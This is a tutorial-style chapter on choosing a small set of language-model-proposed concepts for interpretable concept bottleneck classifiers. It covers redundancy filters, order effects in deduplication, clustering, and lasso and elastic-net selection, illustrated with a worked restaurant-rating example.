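# Choosing a few concepts from a large pool: sparse, greedy and submodular selection

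## How a large pool of proposed concepts becomes a selection problem

Concept selection cuts a long list of candidate properties down to the few that an interpretable classifier will use. The properties are plain phrases, such as "praises the food" or "staff are attentive" for restaurant reviews, and the classifier predicts a review's star rating from how well each phrase describes the review. Experts used to write these lists by hand, which was slow and kept the lists short. A language model can produce hundreds of entries from one query per class, but few people want an explanation that long.

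### Concepts, scores and the predictor on top

A concept is a property, stated in words, that an input can have to some degree. The candidate pool is all the concepts proposed for a task, before any are selected. A concept score is a number or yes/no value for how strongly an input has a concept. The score matrix contains these scores, with a row for each input and a column for each concept.

A concept bottleneck model predicts a text's label using only the text's row in that matrix. The predictor is usually a linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. The weights show which concepts matter across the dataset, and the products show which ones mattered for a single text.

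Koh and colleagues introduced this design for images in 2020, and Ludan, Lyu and colleagues brought it to text in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (2023). For the concept "Menu Variety", they ask a language model how a review describes the variety of the menu, then convert the answer to +1, −1 or 0. In their example, a restaurant review scores positively on "Menu Variety" and "Customer Recommendation" and negatively on "Atmosphere" and "Value for Money", and the weighted sum comes to three stars. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) instead gives the concept "Food" the values positive, negative and unknown. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, use a continuous score, the similarity between an embedding (a numerical representation) of the text and an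 embedding of the concept's wording.

### Why the pools are large and repetitive

Pool size depends mostly on the prompt. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT four hand-written features of negative film reviews, asked for 100 more, and did the same for positive reviews. Two lists of 104 make 208, the size of their film-review pool. Their pool for Yelp reviews has 248 concepts, and the one for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in fourteen classes, has 476. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, request about 90 definitions per round, keep those from earlier rounds, and end up searching pools of around 1,500. Image tasks often have many more classes, so their lists are longer. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, collected 500 sentences per class from GPT-3 and split them into shorter concepts.

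A list of a hundred good things about films is bound to contain near-duplicates. Sun and colleagues list the five concepts that contributed most to their model's prediction for one short film review, and two of them are "Touching and heartfelt moments" and "Unforgettable and heartwarming moments". Prompting for one class at a time also produces pairs of opposites, such as "Clever and unexpected humor" for good films and "Lack of humor or wit" for bad ones.

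### What a short list is good for

Using fewer concepts makes a model easier for the reader to understand. Ludan and colleagues criticize an earlier text method that treated every phrase as a concept, which produced hundreds of thousands of them. They argue that too many concepts stop a user from forming any general picture of the model. Their experiments allow at most 30, though this is a chosen setting and not a measured limit on what people can take in. A model with more concepts can show just the top five for each prediction, which helps a user understand that prediction, but someone checking the whole model in the DBpedia case would still have 471 other concepts to go through.

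A short list also makes the model easier to correct. Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "Overpriced" from their Yelp classifier because what counts as expensive varies between people and places. The predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews (79%) did complain about price, so the edit mostly affected the reviews it was meant to. But the same pool contains "Excessive fees", and someone who wants to remove price complaints from the model entirely has to find every such concept. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AnyBottle* that large vocabularies bring duplicates, which complicate debugging and intervention.

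Evidence from text suggests that a classifier can drop most of its features with little loss of accuracy. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, a linear classifier reached 90.42% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) with 31,477 features and 90.36% with about 94 selected features. Those features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many rarely active components. The components had no names until after selection, so the result applies only loosely to pools of concepts that a language model has written out in words.

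If a language model answers one question per text per concept, scoring DBpedia's 560,000 training texts on 476 concepts takes 266,560,000 calls, as Sun and colleagues point out. Scoring them on ten concepts would take only 5.6 million, but a selection rule that needs every candidate's scores on every text requires all 266,560,000 calls before it can choose the ten. Selecting on a sample avoids most of these calls. Scoring 1,000 texts on all 476 concepts and the other 559,000 on the chosen ten takes about 6.1 million calls, or 2.3% of the original number. Each new text then needs ten calls instead of 476. The number of scores matters much less when the scorer is fast. The embedding method of Sun and colleagues scored all of DBpedia in under two hours, while an 8-billion-parameter language model needed almost nine hours for 1,000 texts.

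### The subset problem and its difficulty

A selection rule is a procedure that takes the candidate pool and returns a smaller set, and the budget *k* is the number of concepts that set may contain. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of text $i$ on concept $j$, let $y_i$ be the label of text $i$, and let $L$ be the loss, a measure of how far a prediction is from the label. With $n$ texts, the ideal rule would find the set $T$ that solves

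$$\min_{|T| \le k} \; \min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\Big(b + \sum_{j \in T} w_j s_{ij},\; y_i\Big).$$

The inner minimization is ordinary model fitting: given a set of concepts, find the best weights $w$ and intercept $b$. Computers do this quickly. The outer minimization runs over sets, and there are a great many of them. A pool of 300 candidates has

$$\binom{300}{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

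subsets of exactly ten. A machine that fitted a million models per second would need about 44,000 years to try them all. For the 1,500 candidates of Barlier and Skrlj, who also use a budget of ten, the count is about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$.

A better algorithm can skip some of these subsets, but probably no algorithm is fast on every instance. In *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, Natarajan (1995) studied how to find the vector $x$ with the fewest non-zero entries such that $\|Ax - b\|_2 \le \epsilon$, given a matrix $A$, a vector $b$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. If $A$ is the score matrix, $b$ the ratings and $x$ the weights, this is concept selection that minimizes the number of concepts for a fixed error tolerance. Natarajan proved that the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size,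 and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, by Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, adapts Natarajan's construction to show that the version that adds a fixed penalty for each non-zero weight is also NP-hard.

Selection remains hard even if a slightly worse answer is acceptable. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) considers instances where a perfect solution with *k* variables is guaranteed to exist, and allows the algorithm to use considerably more than *k* variables and leave some error. It shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds on all such instances.

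These theorems rule out a fast method that comes with a guarantee for every score matrix, but a pool of restaurant concepts is probably not the worst case. (With *k* fixed at ten, the number of subsets grows as the tenth power of the pool size, which is polynomial but still too fast for exhaustive search to be practical.) In practice, people use fast rules that usually give good results. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for instance, picks concepts that together reconstruct image representations. It notes that its subset problem has no closed-form solution and adds concepts greedily, one at a time.

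### When the choice happens

Some rules filter concepts by their wording alone, before any text has a score. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an image method, discards candidates that contain a class name and then near-duplicates in wording. Such rules need no scoring calls, but they can't show whether a concept helps to predict the label. They also tend to leave many concepts in the pool. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) starts with an average of 26.42 unique concepts per class and still has 17.49 after its filters.

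Other rules select concepts after scoring them on the data. Barlier and Skrlj have an inexpensive language model label every row of the dataset for each proposed definition, and only then search the pool for the best ten. Yang and colleagues define a joint objective for the chosen set and the predictor, but in practice they choose the set first, using the training images, and fit the predictor afterwards. Such rules can measure how well a concept separates the classes and how much two concepts overlap on real inputs, but they need the score matrix, or a decent sample of it.

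Selection can also happen while the predictor is being built. Sun and colleagues fit their linear layer with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, so fitting the layer also selects the concepts. Ludan and colleagues never have a complete pool. They look for training texts with similar concept scores but large prediction errors, and prompt a language model for a concept that would tell those texts apart. For example, if the model has only "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality", a three-star review by someone who liked both but found the menu limited gets the same scores as a five-star review by someone who liked everything. Adding "Menu Variety" separates the two. Ludan and colleagues refit the predictor with the new concept, keep the concept if performance improves by more than a threshold, and repeat for 30 rounds. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) also work on text and add concepts to the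 bottleneck step by step, choosing ones that are important to the prediction and that the model can reliably identify.

### Four concepts and a star rating

The score-based rule that needs the least computation ranks the concepts individually. It measures how well each one predicts the label by itself, sorts them, and takes the top *k*. With 300 candidates, this takes 300 small calculations instead of $10^{18}$. An example with invented figures shows how this rule goes wrong. The task is to predict a restaurant review's star rating from four candidate concepts.

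| Concept | Correlation with rating | With A | With A′ | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "praises the food" | 0.60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A′ "calls a dish delicious" | 0.58 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B "staff are attentive" | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| C "good value" | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.9 between A and A′ measures how strongly their scores correlate across reviews, not how alike the two phrases are.

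With squared error as the loss, the best set is the one with the highest $R^2$, the share of the variance in ratings that a linear predictor accounts for. For two concepts whose correlations with the rating are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and whose correlation with each other is $r_{12}$,

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

Set the budget at two. Ranking by individual score picks A and A′, and the formula gives $(0.36 + 0.3364 - 0.6264)/0.19 = 0.368$. A and B give $(0.36 + 0.25 - 0.06)/0.99 = 0.556$. With four candidates it is easy to check every pair:

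| Pair | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| A, B | 0.556 |
| A′, B | 0.534 |
| A, C | 0.450 |
| A′, C | 0.426 |
| A, A′ | 0.368 |
| B, C | 0.340 |

The two concepts with the highest individual scores make the second-worst pair. Even pairing A with C, the weakest of the four, works much better than pairing A with A′.

To see why, start with A alone, which has an $R^2$ of 0.36. A second concept can only contribute through the part of it that A doesn't already predict, and its contribution is

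$$\frac{(r_2 - r_1 r_{12})^2}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

For A′ the numerator is $(0.58 - 0.54)^2$ and the contribution is 0.008. For B the numerator is $(0.50 - 0.06)^2$ and the contribution is 0.196. Nearly all the information A′ provides about the rating is already in A. The fitted weights are also a poor explanation. On standardized scores, A has a weight of 0.41 and A′ has a weight of 0.21, so a reader sees two moderately important facts when there is really only one, that the reviewer liked the food.

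If no two concepts were correlated, each would contribute its squared correlation with the rating, and taking the top *k* would be optimal. Ranking goes wrong because concepts overlap, and language models propose many that do. Raising the budget to three concepts doesn't fix this. Ranking picks A, A′ and B and gets 0.562, while A, B and C get 0.646. All four concepts together reach 0.652, so A′ adds less than 0.01 to the other three.

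## Duplicates and other kinds of redundancy

Concept A′ in the example above is a wasted choice because its scores follow those of A, even though "praises the food" and "calls a dish delicious" share no content word. Concepts can overlap in wording, in scores, or in what they add to the prediction once others are in the set. The most common filters check only the wording.

### Comparing two concepts

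An embedding model turns the phrase for concept $j$ into a vector $e_j$. The usual measure of similar wording is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

$$\cos(e_j, e_l) = \frac{e_j \cdot e_l}{\|e_j\|\,\|e_l\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between two phrases' embeddings equals 1 when the phrases are identical. Embeddings reflect meaning as well as shared words, so "the ocean" is close to "the sea", though how close depends on the model.

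Similarity of scores is the correlation between two columns of the score matrix, where $\bar s_j$ is the average score of concept $j$:

$$r_{jl} = \frac{\sum_i (s_{ij} - \bar s_j)(s_{il} - \bar s_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_{ij} - \bar s_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_{il} - \bar s_l)^2}}.$$

A linear predictor can reverse the sign of a weight, so a correlation of −1 makes two concepts as interchangeable as a correlation of 1. A filter on scores should therefore use the absolute value of the correlation.

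Conditional redundancy depends on the set $T$ already chosen. The marginal gain of a concept is the increase in the objective when the concept joins that set. With $R^2$ as the objective, it is

$$\Delta(j \mid T) = R^2(T \cup \{j\}) - R^2(T),$$

and a concept is conditionally redundant if this is close to zero. For A′ after A, it is 0.008. (A concept that has nothing to do with the rating also has a gain of zero, so a low gain alone doesn't prove overlap.)

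A concept can have a high gain even when it is highly correlated with one already chosen. Suppose A′ still had a correlation of 0.9 with A but only 0.30 with the rating, instead of 0.58. Its contribution after A would be $(0.30 - 0.54)^2/0.19 = 0.303$, which is more than B contributes. The reviews where A and A′ differ would then be very informative about the rating.

Low correlations don't guarantee a gain either. Suppose the pool also contains a concept D, "would recommend the place", whose score is the sum of the standardized scores of A, B and C. Its correlations with A, B and C are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.56, so a filter for pairs correlated above 0.9 would keep it. But D adds nothing once A, B and C have been selected. Deleting it from the pool in advance would still be a mistake, because D by itself reaches an $R^2$ of 0.61, more than any pair in the earlier table.

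### Measuring a whole set

The simplest summaries of a set of $k$ concepts are the mean and the maximum over its pairs:

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{j<l} |r_{jl}| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{j<l} |r_{jl}|.$$

The mean and maximum can also be computed from cosines instead of correlations. For A, A′, B and C, the mean correlation is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.9. The mean can easily hide a duplicate. In a pool of 300, which has 44,850 pairs, one exact duplicate raises it by about 0.00002. The maximum reveals that duplicate, but it is the same whether the pool contains one such pair or fifty.

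The variance inflation factor also catches overlap that involves several concepts at once. For concept $j$ it is

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variance in concept $j$'s scores that a linear fit on the other concepts accounts for. In the four-concept example A and A′ each have a factor of 5.27, B has 1.01 and C has 1. The variance of A's estimated weight is thus 5.27 times what it would be without the overlap, and its standard error is 2.3 times as large. Statisticians often treat values above 5 or 10 as a warning. For A, B, C and D every factor is infinite, although no two of them have a correlation above 0.61.

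The factor needs many more texts than concepts. With 476 unrelated concepts and 1,000 texts, chance alone gives an $R_j^2$ of about 0.48 and a factor of about 1.9. With 476 texts or fewer, every factor is infinite. Because the calculation ignores the label, a high factor doesn't show that a concept is useless for prediction, as the altered A′ illustrates.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

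Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the filters that most later image methods copy. They ask GPT-3 for each class's features, typical surroundings and superclasses, then shorten the list in five steps. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, they start with 177 concepts:

1. Delete concepts longer than 30 characters. This removes three, among them "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)".
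2. Delete concepts whose cosine with any class name exceeds 0.85. This removes ten, such as "a car" and "cars" for the class "automobile".
3. Delete a concept if its cosine with one already in the set exceeds 0.9. This removes another ten.
4. Delete concepts that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, barely detects in the training images. This removes seven.
5. Delete concepts that the trained bottleneck fails to represent accurately. This removes five and leaves 142.

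Steps 2 and 3 combine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder. Step 2 prevents explanations of the form "it is a cat because it is a cat". Step 3 keeps an explanation from repeating the same fact on several lines. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model without filters, its three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car".

The thresholds also removed concepts that were not duplicates. Step 2 removed "animal" because it was too close to "dog", although "animal" separates six of the ten classes from the other four. In step 3, only four of the ten deletions are plain synonyms, such as "a gasoline station" for "a gas station". Five are more specific versions of the concept that was kept. For example, "a large boxy body" presumably describes a truck and "a large, muscular body" a horse, but the filter removed both and kept "a large body",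 which describes either.

The filters made little difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, turning off only the duplicate filter left 151 concepts and raised accuracy from 86.26% to 86.42%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the full set of filters cut 9,087 concepts to 4,380, but without the duplicate filter 6,515 remained. No other single filter had as large an effect on the number of ImageNet concepts, probably because many classes share features. Accuracy was 70.90% without the duplicate filter and 71.89% with all the filters, but Oikarinen and colleagues couldn't make the model without it as sparse as the others and suspect that the larger pool made optimization harder. They chose most cutoffs by trial and error, looking for models that were easy to explain, and expected the filters to reduce accuracy slightly.

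### Later versions, and what carries over to text

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reuses the first three steps with the same thresholds. Filtering by length, class names and duplicates together cut its CIFAR-100 pool by one-third, so that figure doesn't show how much repetition the pool contained.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also keep the limits of 0.85 and 0.9, but from each similar pair they delete the concept with the lower average similarity to the other concepts, so the more typical phrase stays. A separate filter removes roughly the most generic fifth of the pool, including words like "object" that fit almost any image.

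*Concept Flow Models* looks for class names by matching text instead of comparing embeddings. This would miss "a car" when the class is "automobile", and unless the pattern requires whole words, the class "cat" would match "delicate". The method arranges classes in a tree and removes duplicates separately at each branching point, keeping the earlier concept and dropping later ones whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.9. *CEIR* (2023), which learns image representations, keeps concepts that resemble a class instead of removing them, and tags them with the class label.

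Comparing every pair of concepts takes too much computation only when the pool is very large. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore checks each concept against only its 64 nearest neighbors. The 476 DBpedia concepts form 113,050 pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare almost instantly.

The length limit works poorly for text. "Touching and heartfelt moments", from the film-review pool, has exactly 30 characters and would be kept, while its near-duplicate "Unforgettable and heartwarming moments" has 38 and would be removed. Removing one of the two is right, but the limit would do so only because of length, and it would also remove an equally long concept that has no duplicate. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) raises the limit to 40 characters because descriptions of medical images tend to be long, and text concepts probably need at least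 as much room.

How well a class-name filter works depends on the labels. For news topics, it can catch "is about sports" when the class is "Sports". For restaurant ratings, the class names are numbers of stars, so the filter may miss a concept such as "the reviewer was very happy overall", even though it nearly restates the label.

### The same pool in a different order

The usual duplicate filter goes down the list and keeps a concept only if its cosine with every concept kept so far is at most the threshold. As a result, no two kept concepts have a cosine above the threshold, and every discarded concept has a cosine above it with at least one kept concept. Several different sets can satisfy both conditions, and the order of the list determines which one the filter returns.

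In an example with invented numbers, the concepts P ("praises the food"), Q ("enjoyed the meal") and R ("enjoyed the evening") have cosines of 0.92 between P and Q, 0.91 between Q and R, and 0.74 between P and R.

| Threshold | Order P, Q, R | Order Q, P, R | Order R, Q, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | P, Q, R | Q, P, R | R, Q, P |
| 0.90 | P, R | Q | R, P |
| 0.70 | P | Q | R |

At a threshold of 0.90, moving Q to the front halves the number of survivors. Grouping P, Q and R because each is linked to the next would be worse, since the items at the ends of a chain can be very dissimilar. If P and Q have a cosine of 0.9, and so do Q and R, the cosine between P and R can be as low as $2 \times 0.9^2 - 1 = 0.62$. With one more link, the cosine between the two ends can fall to 0.22.

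A lower threshold can even leave more concepts. Suppose S, "liked the dinner", comes first in the list S, Q, P, R, and has a cosine of 0.88 with Q and about 0.8 with P and R. At a threshold of 0.90, Q stays and removes P and R, which leaves two concepts, S and Q. At 0.87, S removes Q, so P and R both stay, which leaves three concepts, S, P and R.

If the list is in the order the language model wrote it, which concepts survive depends partly on which class someone prompted for first. Sorting the list by quality first keeps the better of two near-duplicates. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this for text in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*. Their method, CQG-MBQA, represents a text by its answers to thousands of yes/no questions. They group 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters and ask a language model for questions that get a "yes" inside a cluster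 and a "no" outside it. A question's quality is the share of "yes" answers on sample texts from its own cluster minus the share on sample texts from elsewhere. They take up to four of the best questions per cluster and drop the later of any two whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8.

That allows at most 20,000 questions, and 9,614 remain. Each quality value comes from only five texts inside the cluster and five outside, so it changes in steps of 0.2. Many questions must therefore have the same value, and those can't be ranked against each other by quality.

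### Opposites, companions and special cases

"Praises the food" and "criticizes the food" have opposite meanings, but their embeddings may be similar because the phrases share a topic and differ in only one word. Sun, Huang and colleagues make a similar point about older embeddings that average word vectors, using one sentence saying that most people like Apple and another saying that most people do not. Newer encoders take context into account, but it is still worth testing a few opposites from the pool before setting a similarity threshold.

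Whether deleting one of two opposite concepts loses information depends on how they are scored. If a review scores +1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for neither, and the second concept reverses these values, the correlation is −1 and one concept is enough. With yes/no scores, each concept carries information the other lacks. Suppose 50 of 100 reviews praise the food, 30 don't judge it and 20 criticize it, with average ratings of 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The correlation between the two concepts is only −0.5. "Praises the food" alone accounts for 63% of the variance in ratings that the two explain together, because it gives the same score to reviews that criticize the food and reviews that don't judge it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a related ambiguity in continuous scores, where a negative value could mean that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

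Differently worded concepts that always occur together cause the reverse problem. If a long wait and a packed room are always mentioned in the same reviews, the two concepts have identical scores, but a filter that compares wording will probably keep both. A linear predictor needs only one of them. To a reader they are different facts, and you can't tell from the data which one lowers the rating. If a filter that compares scores keeps "the room was packed", the model will predict the wrong rating for a quiet evening with a slow kitchen.

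The scores for a general concept and its special case can be weakly or strongly correlated, depending on how common the special case is. Suppose reviews get yes/no scores for praising the food and for praising the dessert, and every review that praises the dessert also counts as praising the food. If half of all reviews praise the food and a tenth praise the dessert, the correlation is 0.33. If 45% praise the dessert, it is 0.90. Filters based on wording don't take these frequencies into account. Uyterlinde and colleagues give an example from bird photographs: a text encoder may represent "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" almost identically, even though the difference could matter for telling species apart.

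Deleting one concept from a pair only when both their wording and their scores are close would handle most of these cases better than either test alone. It would keep yes/no opposites, the long wait and the packed room, and the rare dessert. It would also keep both A and A′ if their embeddings are far enough apart, so a later selection rule would still have to handle them. It also requires scoring a sample of texts on every concept.

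### One representative per cluster

Clustering replaces the threshold with a fixed number of groups. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, use it on concepts for text, which they call features. They ask a language model for five features of each of the 500 texts in a dataset, embed the 2,500 phrases, and run k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centers. They use 500 centers, as many as there are texts, and pick one feature at random from each cluster.

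This controls the size of the pool directly, which a cosine threshold can't do. It doesn't guarantee that the survivors are different, because two near-identical phrases can fall on either side of a boundary between clusters. A cluster can also contain phrases that have little in common, and then the random pick discards something that no survivor replaces. Picking the phrase closest to the center, or the one that best separates the classes, would be less arbitrary. (Facility location, one of the submodular objectives discussed later, chooses representatives without forming clusters first.)

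### What happens to text classifiers

Bravansky and colleagues compare random samples of features from before and after this stage. They train a logistic regression on each sample to predict a text's class, with five classes per dataset, and average the results over three subsets of each source. Both samples are drawn before the final stage, which picks features by how well they help a language model reconstruct the texts.

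| Dataset | Features | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 10 | 89.6% | 84.9% |
| DBpedia | 20 | 91.6% | 96.1% |
| DBpedia | 50 | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| New York Times | 10 | 56.1% | 63.3% |
| New York Times | 20 | 66.8% | 74.9% |
| New York Times | 50 | 73.6% | 84.7% |

Accuracy rises in five of the six comparisons, including an 11-point rise with 50 features on the news articles. A random sample from a repetitive pool uses some of its places on duplicates, so removing them should help somewhat. But the same stage also discards features that fewer than 5% of texts have, and a feature that is true of only a handful of the 500 texts can't help a classifier much. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The drop with ten features on DBpedia may be due to chance, since ten random features can easily miss one of the classes.

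The benefit would probably be smaller for a pool with less repetition. *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) uses GPT-3 to write questions about legal web pages, paragraph by paragraph, and reports that only a small fraction of the questions rephrase one another.

Sun, Huang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for their own questions and 0.925 for a comparison set from a simpler prompt, which leaves 10,654 questions. Their own questions are better for judging how similar two sentences are, with an average rank correlation with human ratings of 77.6 (out of 100), against 65.2 for the comparison set. This gives little evidence about deduplication, because the prompt and the threshold both differ and they don't vary the threshold on a fixed pool.

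In a more informative experiment, they vary the number of questions in their own set, and performance on sentence similarity levels off at around 3,000. The other 6,600 or so all passed the 0.8 wording threshold, yet adding them to the first 3,000 barely improves performance.

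## L1-regularized fitting

L1-regularized fitting trains the predictor and chooses the concepts in one step, so its choice takes the label into account, unlike a filter on wording. It adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. A concept whose weights are all zero has no effect on any prediction and can be removed.

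### The objective, and why weights become exactly zero

With squared error as the loss, this method is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1990s. It solves

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j s_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a label that is either 0 or 1, the logistic version replaces the squared error. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability $1/(1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j s_{ij})})$, it solves

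$$\min_{w,\,b} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The elastic net adds a squared term to the penalty, which becomes

$$\lambda \Big(\alpha \sum_j |w_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_j w_j^2\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the lasso penalty, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the ridge penalty, which shrinks weights but doesn't select concepts.

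All three objectives penalize a unit of weight equally for every concept, so the scale of the scores matters. A concept whose scores run from 0.2 to 0.3 needs ten times the weight of one whose scores run from 0 to 1 to have the same effect, so its L1 penalty is ten times as large. The usual remedy is to standardize each column of the score matrix to mean zero and variance one. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) do this for image concepts before fitting the sparse layer in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*.

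To see where the zeros come from, let $\hat y_i$ be the current prediction for text $i$ and let

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)$$

measure how strongly the scores of concept $j$ go along with the remaining errors. Suppose $w_j$ is zero and someone raises it by a tiny amount $\delta$. The loss falls by about $c_j \delta$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda \delta$, so the change is worthwhile only if $c_j$ is greater than $\lambda$. The same argument applies to a negative weight. At the optimum, therefore,

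$$c_j = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j) \;\text{ if } w_j \neq 0, \qquad |c_j| \le \lambda \;\text{ if } w_j = 0.$$

These conditions also hold for the logistic version, with $\hat y_i = p_i$. A ridge penalty has no such threshold. For a small weight $\delta$, the penalty is proportional to $\delta^2$, which is negligible next to $c_j \delta$, so even a very weak concept gets a small nonzero weight.

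If a standardized concept has correlation $r_j$ with a standardized label and is uncorrelated with the other concepts, its lasso weight is $\mathrm{sign}(r_j)\max(|r_j| - \lambda,\, 0)$. Concept C, "good value", has a correlation of 0.30 with the rating. Its weight is 0.10 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and zero at $\lambda = 0.3$ or more. The penalty removes weak concepts and also reduces the weights of the rest.

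### The path through the restaurant example

As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, concepts enter the model one at a time. In the restaurant example, with standardized scores and ratings, A ("praises the food") enters at $\lambda = 0.60$, its correlation with the rating. Until B ("staff are attentive") enters, A's weight is $0.60 - \lambda$ and the value of $c_j$ for B is $0.50 - 0.1(0.60 - \lambda)$. B enters when this value equals $\lambda$, at $\lambda = 0.489$. Similar calculations give the rest of the path.

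| λ | Concept that enters | Set just below this λ | $R^2$ after refitting without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | A | A | 0.360 |
| 0.489 | B | A, B | 0.556 |
| 0.391 | A′ | A, A′, B | 0.562 |
| 0.300 | C | A, A′, B, C | 0.652 |

With two concepts, the lasso chooses A and B, the best of the six pairs, whereas ranking by individual correlation chose A and A′. With three, it adds A′ ("calls a dish delicious"), a near-duplicate of A, and reaches 0.562. A, B and C would reach 0.646, but no value of $\lambda$ selects that set.

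Shrinkage causes the mistake. When A′ enters, A has a weight of 0.20 and B a weight of 0.09, whereas ordinary least squares would give them 0.56 and 0.44. The errors therefore still contain much of what A could explain about the ratings, and the scores of A′ correlate with these errors because they follow the scores of A. As a result, $c_j$ is 0.391 for A′ and 0.30 for C. With least-squares weights for A and B, it would be only 0.036 for A′ and still 0.30 for C.

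The squared term in the elastic net makes this worse. Two weights of 0.2 have the same L1 penalty as one weight of 0.4 but half the squared penalty, so the elastic net tends to spread weight over similar concepts. At $\alpha = 0.5$, A′ enters second, before B, so a selection of two concepts consists of A and A′. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the concepts enter in the same order as for the lasso. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) lists this grouping of correlated features as a strength of the elastic net. Grouping helps if the aim is stable weights, but it fills places on a short list with similar concepts.

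### Ways around shrinkage

Deleting A′ from the pool before fitting solves the problem in this example. A and B then enter as before, C enters at 0.30, and the three-concept set is the best one. But a filter on wording might not catch A′.

Refitting the chosen concepts without a penalty improves their weights but doesn't change which concepts are chosen. With three concepts, at $\lambda$ just above 0.30, refitting raises $R^2$ from the shrunken lasso model's 0.395 to 0.562, but the concepts are still A, A′ and B. *Take 5* (2023), an image method, goes further and fine-tunes the features after the sparse fit. This is riskier when concepts have a stated meaning, because the scores for "praises the food" could drift toward whatever predicts the rating.

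The adaptive lasso, due to Hui Zou, changes the choice itself by giving each concept its own price. It starts with an ordinary fit on the whole pool, which gives initial weights $\hat w_j$, and then uses the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{|\hat w_j|}.$$

In the example, the initial weights are 0.39 for A, 0.19 for A′, 0.44 for B and 0.30 for C, so the penalty per unit of weight is about twice as large for A′ as for A. A now enters at 0.232, B at 0.220, C at 0.090 and A′ only at 0.012, so the adaptive lasso selects A, B and C when choosing three concepts. The initial weights have to come from a joint fit. If they were the individual correlations, A′ would have almost the same penalty as A and would again enter before C. But a joint fit is unreliable in a large pool of near-duplicates, and ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are more concepts than texts, so the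 initial fit then needs a ridge penalty.

*Concept Flow Models* instead selects concepts for images by fitting a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, summing each concept's absolute weights over the classes, and keeping the concepts with the highest totals. In the restaurant example, ranking by weight gives A, B and C as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.216, because a weaker penalty shrinks the weights less, and A′ gets little weight once A has most of the weight the fit requires.

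But ranking by weight can fail badly when several phrases express the same fact equally well. Suppose three paraphrases of "praises the food" each have a correlation of 0.60 with the rating and 0.9 with one another. Without a penalty, each gets a weight of $0.60/2.8 = 0.21$, so all three rank below "good value", which has a weight of 0.30. A short list could then leave out the food, although it is the best single predictor of the rating.

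*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) deals with a similar weakness in text. It looks for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish two classes of texts, keeps the top 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 on a screening measure, and fits an L1-penalized logistic regression to them. Because the weights are biased and depend on how many features are in the fit, it ranks each feature by its median position across several fits. (Stability selection, a later topic, uses repeated fits in a more formal way.)

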